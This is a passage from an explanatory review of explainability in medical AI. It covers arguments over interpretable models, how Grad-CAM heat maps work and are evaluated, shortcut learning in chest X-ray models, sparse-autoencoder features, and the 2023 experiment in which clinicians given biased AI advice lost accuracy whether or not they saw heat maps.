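Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misguided because medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. Blackman and Veerapen recount the opposing argument that clinicians routinely use MRI results without being able to explain how the scanner works. The two examples are compatible because the people who run a scanner need to know how it fails, but the physician who receives the result can know much less. For AI, that would mean having trained hospital staff who understand and monitor the model, rather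 than putting an explanation on every physician's screen.

The comparison with drugs has another weakness, which is a stronger argument for explanations. A drug is the same for every patient, whereas an AI tool gives different advice for each patient, and the physician must decide each time whether to accept it. A trial can show that the tool helps patients on average, but not which individual recommendations are wrong. An explanation that helped the physician spot the wrong ones would add something that validation cannot provide, but only experiments with clinicians can establish whether any explanation does.

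### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes and build interpretable models. She agrees with the 2021 critics about post hoc explanations but disagrees about the remedy. As Hatherley and colleagues describe her case, she considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, especially where the data are structured and the features meaningful, as they often are in medicine. She argues that interpretability may even increase accuracy, because developers who can read a model can see what went wrong and process the data better the next time. She would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless someone shows that no interpretable model can match them. Cinà and colleagues point to a stroke prediction model that was as readable as an ordinary clinical score and performed as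 well as the most accurate machine learning methods.

Blackman and Veerapen reply with a mathematical argument. Let *A* be the set of all algorithms that could do a task and *E* the subset that people can understand. The best algorithm in *E* can at most equal the best in *A*, so requiring explainability can lower the highest attainable accuracy but never raise it. This is true, but no developer has the best possible algorithm. Rudin claims that developers, with limited data and time, get further with models they can read. Blackman and Veerapen accept that a particular explainable model may beat a particular black box, so their argument does not help a hospital choose between two products.

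Interpretable models probably lose more accuracy on some tasks than on others. Babic and colleagues expect the loss to be greatest for images and genetic sequences, which contain enormous numbers of inputs, and note that a general requirement for interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning. Rudin and a coauthor cite several image-recognition studies that added interpretability constraints to deep networks without losing much accuracy.

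For some decisions, Babic and colleagues would themselves choose an interpretable model even if it were less accurate. Their example is a system that estimates kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, where patients are owed a fair procedure with rules fixed and visible in advance. *“Just” accuracy?* likewise argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when hospitals allocate scarce resources.

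Hatherley and colleagues extend the case to ordinary clinical care. Accurate advice doesn't help patients if clinicians ignore it, and people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when they find the algorithm opaque. A less accurate system that clinicians understand could therefore produce better results than a more accurate one they don't.

An invented example shows how much more often physicians would have to follow a less accurate interpretable model for it to help patients more than a black box. Physicians diagnose 200 patients as having pneumonia or not, and without help they are right in 140 cases. The black box is right in 170, because it corrects 45 of the physicians' 60 mistakes but gets 15 of their 140 correct cases wrong. The interpretable model is right in 160, with 40 corrections and 20 new mistakes. If physicians adopt the black box's answer in 40% of disagreements,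 they gain 18 correct diagnoses and lose six, for a total of 152. To match that with the interpretable model, they would have to adopt its answer in 60% of disagreements, gaining 24 and losing 12. Above that rate, the interpretable model is better for patients. If being able to read the model also helped physicians reject its mistakes, a smaller increase in adoption would be enough.

Explanations may not help people catch a model's errors. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi described a study in which people caught fewer obvious errors when a model displayed the formula behind its decision than when it gave no explanation. The model was transparent, so the concern applies to interpretable models as well as post hoc explanations.

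Hatherley and colleagues claim only that the less accurate system may sometimes be better, and they accept that black boxes could bring substantial benefits. Their argument is a good objection to choosing tools by accuracy alone, as a hospital might after external validation, but not to the trials that Babic and colleagues recommend, since a trial could compare how many patients each system helped. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also prefers models that are interpretable by design, both to post hoc explanation and to relying on a model's record alone.

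### Reasons to contest advice and inform patients

Cinà and colleagues defend post hoc explanations. They concede that the techniques can be wrong and that users misread them, but they argue that researchers also misuse p-values, and that this is not a good reason to abandon significance testing. They recommend training users properly. The comparison is weaker for heat maps, because people can learn the exact definition of a p-value, but a physician cannot learn through training what the model detected in the highlighted region.

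Their better argument is that clinicians can weigh an explanation alongside everything else they know. If the explanation shows that the system treated lab results as normal when they worry the clinician, she has a reason to distrust its prediction. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* likewise proposes that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they can evaluate it and give patients what they need for an informed choice. However, the article finds all current approaches somewhat unsatisfactory.

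Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician with other knowledge to draw on can assess a recommended treatment and justify her plan to the patient without the system's explanation, while a clinician with none cannot assess the explanation either. But clinicians often have only some of the relevant knowledge. Suppose the woman with suspected pneumonia has rheumatoid arthritis, which keeps her C-reactive protein high. Her physician does not know whether she has pneumonia, but he knows that this result is weak evidence of it. A list showing that the result added 14 percentage points to the model's estimate would help him, provided that the list was faithful to the model. He could get similar help by rerunning the model with her C-reactive protein left out or set to normal, as Babic and colleagues suggest.

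The need to inform patients is a weaker reason to require explanations. Doctors already obtain consent to treat idiopathic diseases, whose causes are unknown, and Blackman and Veerapen see no greater obstacle to consent when a black box helps make the diagnosis. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

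Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, propose minimum standards that depend on the clinical situation and its risks. An explanation would have to be sufficient for doctors and patients to understand the model's clinical implications, but it would not have to be exhaustive. For the pneumonia tool, that might include what an estimate of 82% means and how often such estimates prove right. Validation provides both, so the tool could meet such a standard without any account of how the model works internally. Cinà and colleagues suggest a different compromise, in which regulators would let developers choose an explanation technique but make them justify the choice.

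### One recommendation and many

Explanations may be too unreliable to justify individual recommendations but still help reveal faults across many cases. The 2021 papers argue against the first use but do not rule out the second. Ghassemi and colleagues limit their conclusion to decisions about individual patients, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute reports Ghassemi's view that explanations can and should help people audit and monitor systems. Babic and colleagues allow that researchers may use many approximations of a black-box model to generate hypotheses and improve the model. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

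The second use is less demanding because auditors can check what they find. Suppose an auditor reviews heat maps for 500 X-rays that the tool classed as pneumonia, and in 90 of them the warmest area is a label that one type of portable machine prints in the corner. Some of those maps may be wrong, but she needs them only to decide what to test. She can cover the label, run the tool again and see whether its estimates fall. She can also compare its accuracy on images with and without the label.

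External validation could miss this fault. If the second hospital also uses the portable machine for its sickest patients, the label will predict pneumonia there too, and the model will look accurate. Cinà and colleagues therefore call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and explanations could help developers discard implausible models before starting one. They could also show trialists which patient characteristics to balance between trial groups.

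An audit that finds nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. A model might rely on the overall brightness of an image, which no single warm area on a heat map would reveal. Reviewing more maps does not help if the method makes the same mistake in all of them.

Reviews in individual specialties have since taken up the 2021 criticisms. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that many explanation techniques may add to the uncertainty they are supposed to remove. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* concludes that interpretability can support but never replace prospective clinical validation. It also recommends testing whether explanations stay stable when the image changes slightly, and checking them against experts' outlines of the lesions. The 90 maps that exposed the corner label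 would fail the check against outlines.

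## Heat maps and decoded features in chest X-ray models

Comparing a heat map with a radiologist's outline of a lesion can show whether the map marks the diseased area, but not whether the model used that area to reach its output. Researchers have therefore added tests that change the model or the image and measure the effect on the map or the output. They have run both kinds of test on chest X-ray models, and a method that does well on one test often fails another.

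### How Grad-CAM computes a heat map

Most of these studies include Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional neural networks. These networks pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last such layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that record how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. The grid is 14 by 14 in two networks that *Grad-CAM* describes.

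Suppose a network has classified the X-ray of the 71-year-old woman with suspected pneumonia. The software takes the network's raw score for pneumonia, *y*, before the network converts it to a probability. It then calculates how much a tiny increase in each number on each grid would change that score. These rates of change are the gradients. Averaging them over the grid gives each feature map *k* a single weight:

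αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and Z is the number of cells, 196 for a 14-by-14 grid. The software multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results, cell by cell:

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colors it.

In an invented example, a network has only two feature maps. One responds to hazy texture and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to sharp bone edges and has a weight of −0.2. Over the woman's lower right lung their values are 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the area appears warm. Over her collarbone the values are 0 and 5. The total is −1, which becomes zero, so the area stays blank.

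The collarbone is blank on the heat map, so the physician cannot see that it lowered the pneumonia score. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because maps that keep them sometimes highlight more than the class in question. Averaging also loses information because it gives a pattern the same weight everywhere, even if the pattern matters more in one part of the image. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each of the map's 14 columns covers about 143 pixels, which is too coarse to show the edge of a small nodule.

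### Overlap with a radiologist's outline

To compare a heat map with an outline, researchers usually choose a threshold and keep only the warmer part of the map. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that this part and the outline share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Suppose a radiologist outlines 100 small squares on the woman's X-ray, and the warmer part of the map covers 300 squares, including 80 of those. Together they cover 320, so the IoU is 80/320, or 0.25. A stricter threshold might keep only 60 squares, 50 of them inside the outline. The IoU would then rise to 50/110, or 0.45, even though the heat map itself is the same.

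A map scores a hit if its warmest point lies inside the outline. Hit rate is the share of images with a hit, and it needs no threshold. Hit rate and IoU can disagree widely. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) includes a map for fluid around the lung that scores a hit but has an IoU of only 0.078.

Their study compared seven heat map methods with radiologists on ten X-ray findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew a second set as the human benchmark. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its average IoU was 26.6% below the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% below theirs (15.0% to 43.2%). The largest gap in IoU, 76.2%, was for lung lesions, and Grad-CAM generally did worse on small or irregular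 abnormalities. For consolidation, the dense shadowing typical of pneumonia, its IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists', though.

The radiologists had an advantage because they knew which findings were present. The main comparison also favored the maps, because it left out cases where the model had missed the finding or reported one that was absent. Physicians most need a map to look wrong in those cases, so that they can notice the model's error.

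A high overlap score also needs a baseline. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged the outlines from their training and validation images into one fixed picture and used it as the "heat map" for every patient. They scored overlap across all thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For pneumonia, the fixed picture scored 0.465, higher than all eight real methods except XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image and scored 0.519. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the fixed picture scored 0.142, and only XRAI, at 0.224, was significantly better. Networks trained to locate disease scored 0.596 for pneumonia and 0.404 for pneumothorax, so a hospital that mainly wants to know where the abnormality is would do better with one of those.

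The choice of outline can make the test even easier to pass. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* measured overlap with the whole lung, so a map that highlighted the woman's healthy left lung would still get credit. The paper cautions that this overlap does not establish whether a map locates the lesion.

### Scrambling the weights and retraining the model

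A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. Replacing them with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognize pneumonia, so a heat map that reflects what the network learned should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomizing the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and comparing each resulting map with the original. They used ordinary photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

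Grad-CAM's maps and maps of the plain gradient at each pixel changed when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels and discards negative ones along the way, stayed the same even when every weight was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds contours in a picture without any model. On a chest X-ray, such a filter would outline the ribs and lungs, and a physician could easily mistake those outlines for an explanation.

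In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized over 95% of those labels but did no better than chance on new images. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, still produced maps that clearly showed the digit's shape. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

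Arun and colleagues repeated the first test on X-rays. A method passed if the map from the scrambled network resembled the original less than maps of randomly chosen X-rays resembled each other. To test repeatability, they also trained the same type of network twice from different random starting points and compared the two sets of maps. A method passed this test if its similarity score was above 0.5, where the maximum is 1. The table gives their results for six of the eight methods.

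| Method | Overlaps disease better than the fixed picture | Changes when weights are scrambled | Similar after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Neither dataset | Both | Pneumonia only |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the two combined) | Neither | Both | Both |
| Plain gradient | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither |
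| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both |

XRAI had the best overlap and the highest repeatability, yet its maps did not change enough when the network's weights were randomized. These results are compatible. An edge detector, for example, would be perfectly repeatable because it ignores the model, so a stable map close to the lesion may reflect the image more than the network. For pneumonia, maps from two of the methods not in the table overlapped the disease better when the network's weights were random than when it was trained.

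Poor repeatability is harder to interpret, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not match, but treat similarity as desirable.

Guided backpropagation passed the scrambling test here after failing it in 2018. This may be partly because Arun and colleagues set their own pass mark. The images also matter, since the plain gradient passed for pneumonia but failed for pneumothorax with the same type of network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data and the task, and guided backpropagation passed its modified version of the test as well. A developer therefore can't cite Grad-CAM's pass on photographs as evidence about a new X-ray model. Even on the right images, a badly misleading map could pass, because the test only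 shows that the map depends on the model's weights in some way.

### A bad explanation or a bad model

Suppose the model correctly labels the woman's X-ray as showing pneumonia, but the heat map highlights her shoulder. The model may have detected the pneumonia properly, and the map may be wrong about which part of the image the model used. Or the map may be accurate, and the model relied on something near the shoulder that happens to go with pneumonia. The model and the map could also both be at fault. Saporta and colleagues call the first possibility their "nightmare scenario", since developers might reject a good model because of a bad map. Heat maps are meant to reveal the second possibility.

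Overlap cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it measures only plausibility. For example, the study's model detected support devices such as tubes and wires very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Grad-CAM's warmest point fell on a device in only 35.7% of images. A 14-by-14 grid may be too coarse for a thin wire, or the model could have inferred the devices from other signs that a patient was very ill.

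Deletion tests, which blank out the areas that a map ranks highest, provide better evidence. If a map ranks the woman's shoulder highest, but covering her shoulder leaves the model's estimate at 82% and covering her lower right lung cuts it to 40%, the map is probably wrong about which area the model relied on.

However, the way researchers cover an area can change the result. A black square resembles nothing in the training images, so the model may react to the square instead of the missing lung. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes how researchers tried more realistic replacements because replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort these tests. Results also depend on the size of the removed patches and on whether researchers track the score for the model's predicted class or the correct one. As with the clues deleted from exam questions,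 covering one lung may barely change the output if the other also shows pneumonia.

Most of the work up to 2022 tested convolutional classifiers, which give a score for each finding. Newer systems include vision-language models, which take images and text and can answer in words. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heat maps from medical vision-language models in three ways. The first test compared the maps' overlap with the diseased area to their overlap with boxes the researchers had shifted, resized or placed far away. This was a stricter version of the idea behind Arun and colleagues' fixed picture. The second used radiologists' outlines from the dataset released by Saporta and colleagues. The third covered patches of the image in turn, running the model 256 times per case, to see whether the patches marked as important affected the output.

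Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three tests, while the comparison classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all. So the poor results of 2020 and 2022 don't show that every heat map from a conventional classifier is unreliable, but good results for those classifiers don't carry over to vision-language models. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which included X-rays of collapsed lungs, reports that larger models do not reliably produce better-placed maps.

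### Finding shortcuts

Exposing bad models has been one of the most useful applications of heat maps. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that AI could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system the same way those teams had. They took 408 X-rays of infected patients from scientific publications and websites, and over 112,000 uninfected X-rays from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, medical or not, would help a network tell them apart. The system lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

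The researchers then made heat maps with a method related to integrated gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, and the letters marking the left or right side of the image. The style of these letters differed between the two collections.

To check whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. In the pair they report, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose about a millionfold for the uninfected one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches, none lowered the infected patient's odds as much, and only four raised the uninfected patient's odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the estimated odds.

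DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to use explanation methods before clinical deployment, because testing at another hospital may not be enough. They found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body in images from new hospitals. A shortcut based on either could therefore go undetected in testing at another hospital, as could one based on a portable machine's label.

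The study is weaker evidence for relying on heat maps alone. The researchers already had two reasons to suspect a problem, the poor results in Spain and the way the data had been collected. Integrated gradients, a method related to theirs, failed the scrambling test on both of Arun and colleagues' X-ray datasets. The finding about the letters is convincing because of the swap, which would have been just as convincing if someone had thought of it without a heat map.

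Explanations help much less when nobody knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artifacts in training images and confirmed that the models relied on them. They then tested whether three types of explanation would reveal this to a user who did not know which artifact to expect. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artifacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A blur, like overall brightness, has no single location for a heat map to mark.

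Methods that score parts of the image, as heat maps do, also falsely indicated that the model relied on certain artifacts. A map is therefore hard to interpret without a follow-up experiment. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted relevant parts of the lungs, while finer-grained maps also highlighted heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. The study says only that these may be shortcuts, since the maps alone can't confirm that the models relied on them.

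*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism about explanations and argues that some may detect unknown artifacts. It evaluates them by comparing explanations of models that rely on an artifact with explanations of models that don't. Researchers can reasonably rank methods this way, but a hospital that has bought one model has no version without the artifact problem to compare it with.

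To look for unexpected cues another way, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make uninfected X-rays resemble infected ones, and the reverse, then looked at what it had changed. It altered the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the letters and the brightness of the image borders. Their classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the other group. This method doesn't require anyone to name a cue in advance, but someone still has to notice and understand the changes.

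Once investigators suspect that a model relies on a particular cue, they can test for it directly without a heat map. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), people without medical expertise labeled chest drains on X-rays of collapsed lungs. With such labels, investigators can compare how often a model detects collapsed lungs in patients with and without a drain. The patients without a drain matter most, because doctors may not have found their collapsed lungs yet.

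### Decoding a model's internal features

Concept activation vectors, which test a model's sensitivity to a chosen concept such as spiky margins, were among the explanations that failed to reveal unknown artifacts in the 2022 experiment. Sparse autoencoders offer a way around having to choose the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite another model's internal activity as a combination of features, of which only a few are active for any one image. If *x* is the list of numbers that the model produces internally for an X-ray, the autoencoder approximates it as

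x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction in the model's activity, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards an accurate approximation in which nearly all the *f* values are zero. For the woman with pneumonia, three might be active out of thousands. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the images that activate it most. If hers turned out to represent shadowing in the lower lung, an enlarged heart and the label of a portable X-ray machine, an auditor would learn of a possible shortcut without having suspected it.

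In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to foundation models, large models trained for general use on medical images. At best, the features accounted for 94.1% of the variation in the original activity. Ten features recovered up to 87.8% of performance on later tasks. A language model named the features, and the researchers could use them to retrieve similar images or find images that matched a description.

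These are good results for compression and suggest that the features capture real content, but they provide less support for using the features as explanations. The 5.9% of variation that the best version leaves out could include something rare but decisive, such as the sign of an uncommon disease. Good performance with ten features shows that those features contain most of the information a task needs, but an existing diagnostic tool may use other information. A language model can also give a feature a plausible name when the feature actually responds to something else.

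*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) tried to write radiology reports by combining verbal descriptions of the features active in an image. A language model wrote the descriptions using existing text paired with the X-rays. Relying on that text could hide the shortcuts an auditor wants to find. For example, if a feature responds to signs of a portable X-ray machine, but radiologists' reports on those images mostly discuss pneumonia and don't mention the machine, the language model may well name the feature "pneumonia".

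The researchers generated counterfactual images, altered to show what a feature represents. These could expose a wrong name if, for example, a feature named for a shadow in the lung produced the machine's label instead. A specialist radiologist also assessed the finished reports, but an accurate, well-written report may still rest on misnamed features. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends decoding to a model that handles both images and text, where the same naming errors are just as possible.

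The most important check for an auditor would be to turn off one feature inside the working diagnostic model, leave everything else alone, and measure how much each patient's estimate changed. This is the equivalent of swapping the letters on an X-ray. If turning off the supposed pneumonia feature lowered the woman's 82% estimate but had no effect on patients whose X-rays came from a fixed machine, the feature would be mislabeled.

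## The 2023 experiment with biased models and heat maps

Clinicians cannot run experiments like these on a model while treating a patient, and usually have only a heat map to judge it by. In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* in *JAMA*. This randomized experiment tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. Clinicians' accuracy fell sharply when they saw biased advice, and adding heat maps made no statistically significant difference.

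### The vignettes and the built-in biases

The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat US hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have more than one.

Each clinician worked through nine vignettes in a web survey, each giving a patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital physicians, the first two vignettes came without AI advice, the next six came with it, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Clinicians assessed all three diagnoses in every vignette, and the researchers measured accuracy as the share they got right. A clinician who recognized a patient's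 heart failure but wrongly added pneumonia would get two of the three right.

Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one. The trial registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases, and each clinician encountered one of them. The first biased model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The second always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and the third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Each biased model kept its standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

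These are exaggerated versions of faults that a model can learn from its training data. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) that neural networks can identify a patient's age group and body mass index from a single X-ray, scoring at least 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. Networks could also detect how an image had been processed. When heart failure was unusually common among older patients in the training data, a network trained in the standard way scored only 0.66 at diagnosing it in a group of patients without that pattern. A training method designed to avoid using age as a shortcut raised the score to 0.84.

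About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map with each AI prediction. The biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to Malcom and Smith's account of the study for the university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had deliberately made the fault obvious, with the model completely focused on areas unrelated to the disease. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the prediction.

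Even when a heat map highlights obviously irrelevant areas, the clinician has to interpret it. For example, an 84-year-old man might have heart failure but not pneumonia. The biased model rates pneumonia as very likely, and the map highlights his ribs and spine. His physician has to notice that the highlighted areas are outside the lungs, recognize that bones are poor evidence of pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction is unreliable, even though pneumonia is common at his age. The map doesn't show that the model is using bone density to estimate age. If she assumes that the model has detected something subtle, or that the map is slightly misplaced, she may still accept the diagnosis.

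### What the researchers randomized

The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of six groups, which covered three model biases, each with and without heat maps. Heat maps were shown to 226 clinicians and not to the other 231. Random assignment makes the two sets comparable, which supports conclusions about the maps' effects.

Comparisons with the baseline are less reliable. All the clinicians began with the two vignettes that had no AI advice, so changes from baseline could partly reflect practice, fatigue or the difficulty of later cases. Those influences should have been similar with and without heat maps, so comparing the two groups largely cancels them out.

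Baseline accuracy was 73%. The table combines the accuracy figures from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* with the changes reported by The Hospitalist.

| Advice shown | Accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, without heat maps | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard, with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased, without heat maps | 61.7% | −11.3 |
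| Biased, with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

Biased advice mainly lowered clinicians' specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom they correctly judge not to have it. The design made this likely, because all three biases pushed the model toward finding a disease. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that systematically misses disease in some group of patients.

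### What the 9.1-point fall means

The registered hypothesis was that biased models would reduce accuracy and that heat maps would help clinicians recover part of the loss. Comparing biased advice with and without heat maps tests the second part. Accuracy was slightly higher with the maps, by 2.3 percentage points according to Healthcare Dive (2.2 from the rounded figures in the table), but the difference was not statistically significant.

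The 9.1-point fall among clinicians who saw biased advice and heat maps is measured from a baseline with neither, so it combines the effects of both. Without the maps, accuracy fell 11.3 points, which shows that the bad advice alone was enough to produce a loss of that size. Afroogh and colleagues cite the 9.1-point figure immediately after saying that explanations can impair people's ability to detect AI errors. They correctly add that the explanations failed to help clinicians recognize the bias, but they leave out the result without explanations. A reader could easily conclude that the heat maps made clinicians less accurate, although the observed fall was slightly smaller with the maps than without them.

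The same problem can arise with other experiments. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, a study on antidepressants, clinicians' accuracy fell significantly, from 0.357 with no recommendation to 0.262 when a wrong recommendation came with a feature-based explanation. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the wrong recommendation.

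With standard advice, clinicians improved by 4.4 points when they saw heat maps and by 2.9 points when they saw the same kind of advice without them. The maps therefore accounted for only 1.5 points of the improvement, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

So the experiment does not support the claim that heat maps made clinicians trust bad advice more. It is, however, evidence against hospitals relying on physicians to spot a biased tool from its heat maps, because clinicians remained much less accurate than at baseline even when the maps were meant to look wrong.

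### Could the experiment have missed a benefit?

The heat maps may have had an effect even though the result was not significant, and a rough calculation suggests how large an effect the study could have missed. Each clinician made nine assessments while using a biased model, three of which concerned the diagnosis affected by the bias. If all nine count as independent, the margin of error around the 2.3-point difference is about 3 points either way. If only the three affected assessments count, it is about 5 points. With the wider margin, the data are compatible with heat maps undoing more than half of the 11.3-point loss or adding slightly to it.

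On the same assumptions, the maps would have needed to recover roughly 4 to 7 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit, such as 2 or 3 points, which would be worth having even though it would leave clinicians far below their baseline.

The biased model diagnosed pneumonia in every patient over 80, and its heat maps were designed to expose the fault. Such a bias is easier to catch than one that raises the estimate for older patients by a few points, so the test favored heat maps. But clinicians saw only three vignettes with the biased model. Someone who used it for months might notice the pattern even without a map.

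The participants may also have been unusually poor readers of heat maps. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used a clinical decision support tool before. (AuntMinnie reports 572 participants, more than the 457 in the registration, so these percentages may not describe exactly the same group.) The median age was 34, and The Hospitalist notes that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. Radiologists, for example, might be quicker to question a map that highlights bone. None of the six groups received special training in reading the maps, so the study did not test the effect of such training.

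The experiment also cannot show how other kinds of explanation would perform. A heat map covers only the image, but some tools also use other data. *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning (2021)* describes a model for the same three diagnoses that did better with X-rays and patient records together than with either alone. A heat map for this kind of model would not reveal that it had relied on a laboratory result or the patient's recorded age. A written statement such as "age over 80 contributed most to this estimate" would expose the pneumonia bias much more directly than warm colors over the ribs.

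Finally, the participants were answering a survey and had no patients to treat. In *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, an editorial published with the study, Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) discuss automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice over one's own judgment. AuntMinnie quotes their view that time pressure will probably make the resulting errors worse. That is plausible, but clinicians may also take more care when a real patient could be harmed, so the effect in a hospital could be larger or smaller than in the survey. The editorial adds that deferring to a model may benefit patients where the model performs well, as at the invented hospital A.

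### Later experiments

Part of the Michigan team has since run another experiment with the same three diagnoses. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine states and tested whether withholding bad predictions protects clinicians from them. The experiment used no heat maps or other explanations, so it does not replicate the 2023 test of explanations, but it does provide new evidence on the harm from wrong advice.

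The analysis covered only conditions for which the system had identified potentially harmful predictions. Clinicians chose the right treatment in 62% of decisions without AI and in 50% when they saw the wrong predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and told clinicians that it was deferring to them, they chose correctly in 55% of decisions, which was not significantly different from their accuracy without AI. But clinicians who were told of the deferral failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. The researchers suggest that some may have read the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this.

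The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The system withheld every wrong prediction, and the researchers made it imperfect by having it withhold some correct ones too. A heat map would almost certainly be less reliable at warning clinicians about bad advice. If clinicians can misread even an explicit statement that the AI has no advice to give, they can also misread a colored patch on an X-ray.

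The researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome but reported treatment accuracy in the main text, explaining that treatment affects patients more directly. They put the diagnostic results in an appendix and described the trends as consistent. Readers can check the change because the plan was public.

Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision support before, withholding wrong predictions restored accuracy to its baseline, while the other 181 recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. This analysis was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians, so experience may not be the reason for the difference.

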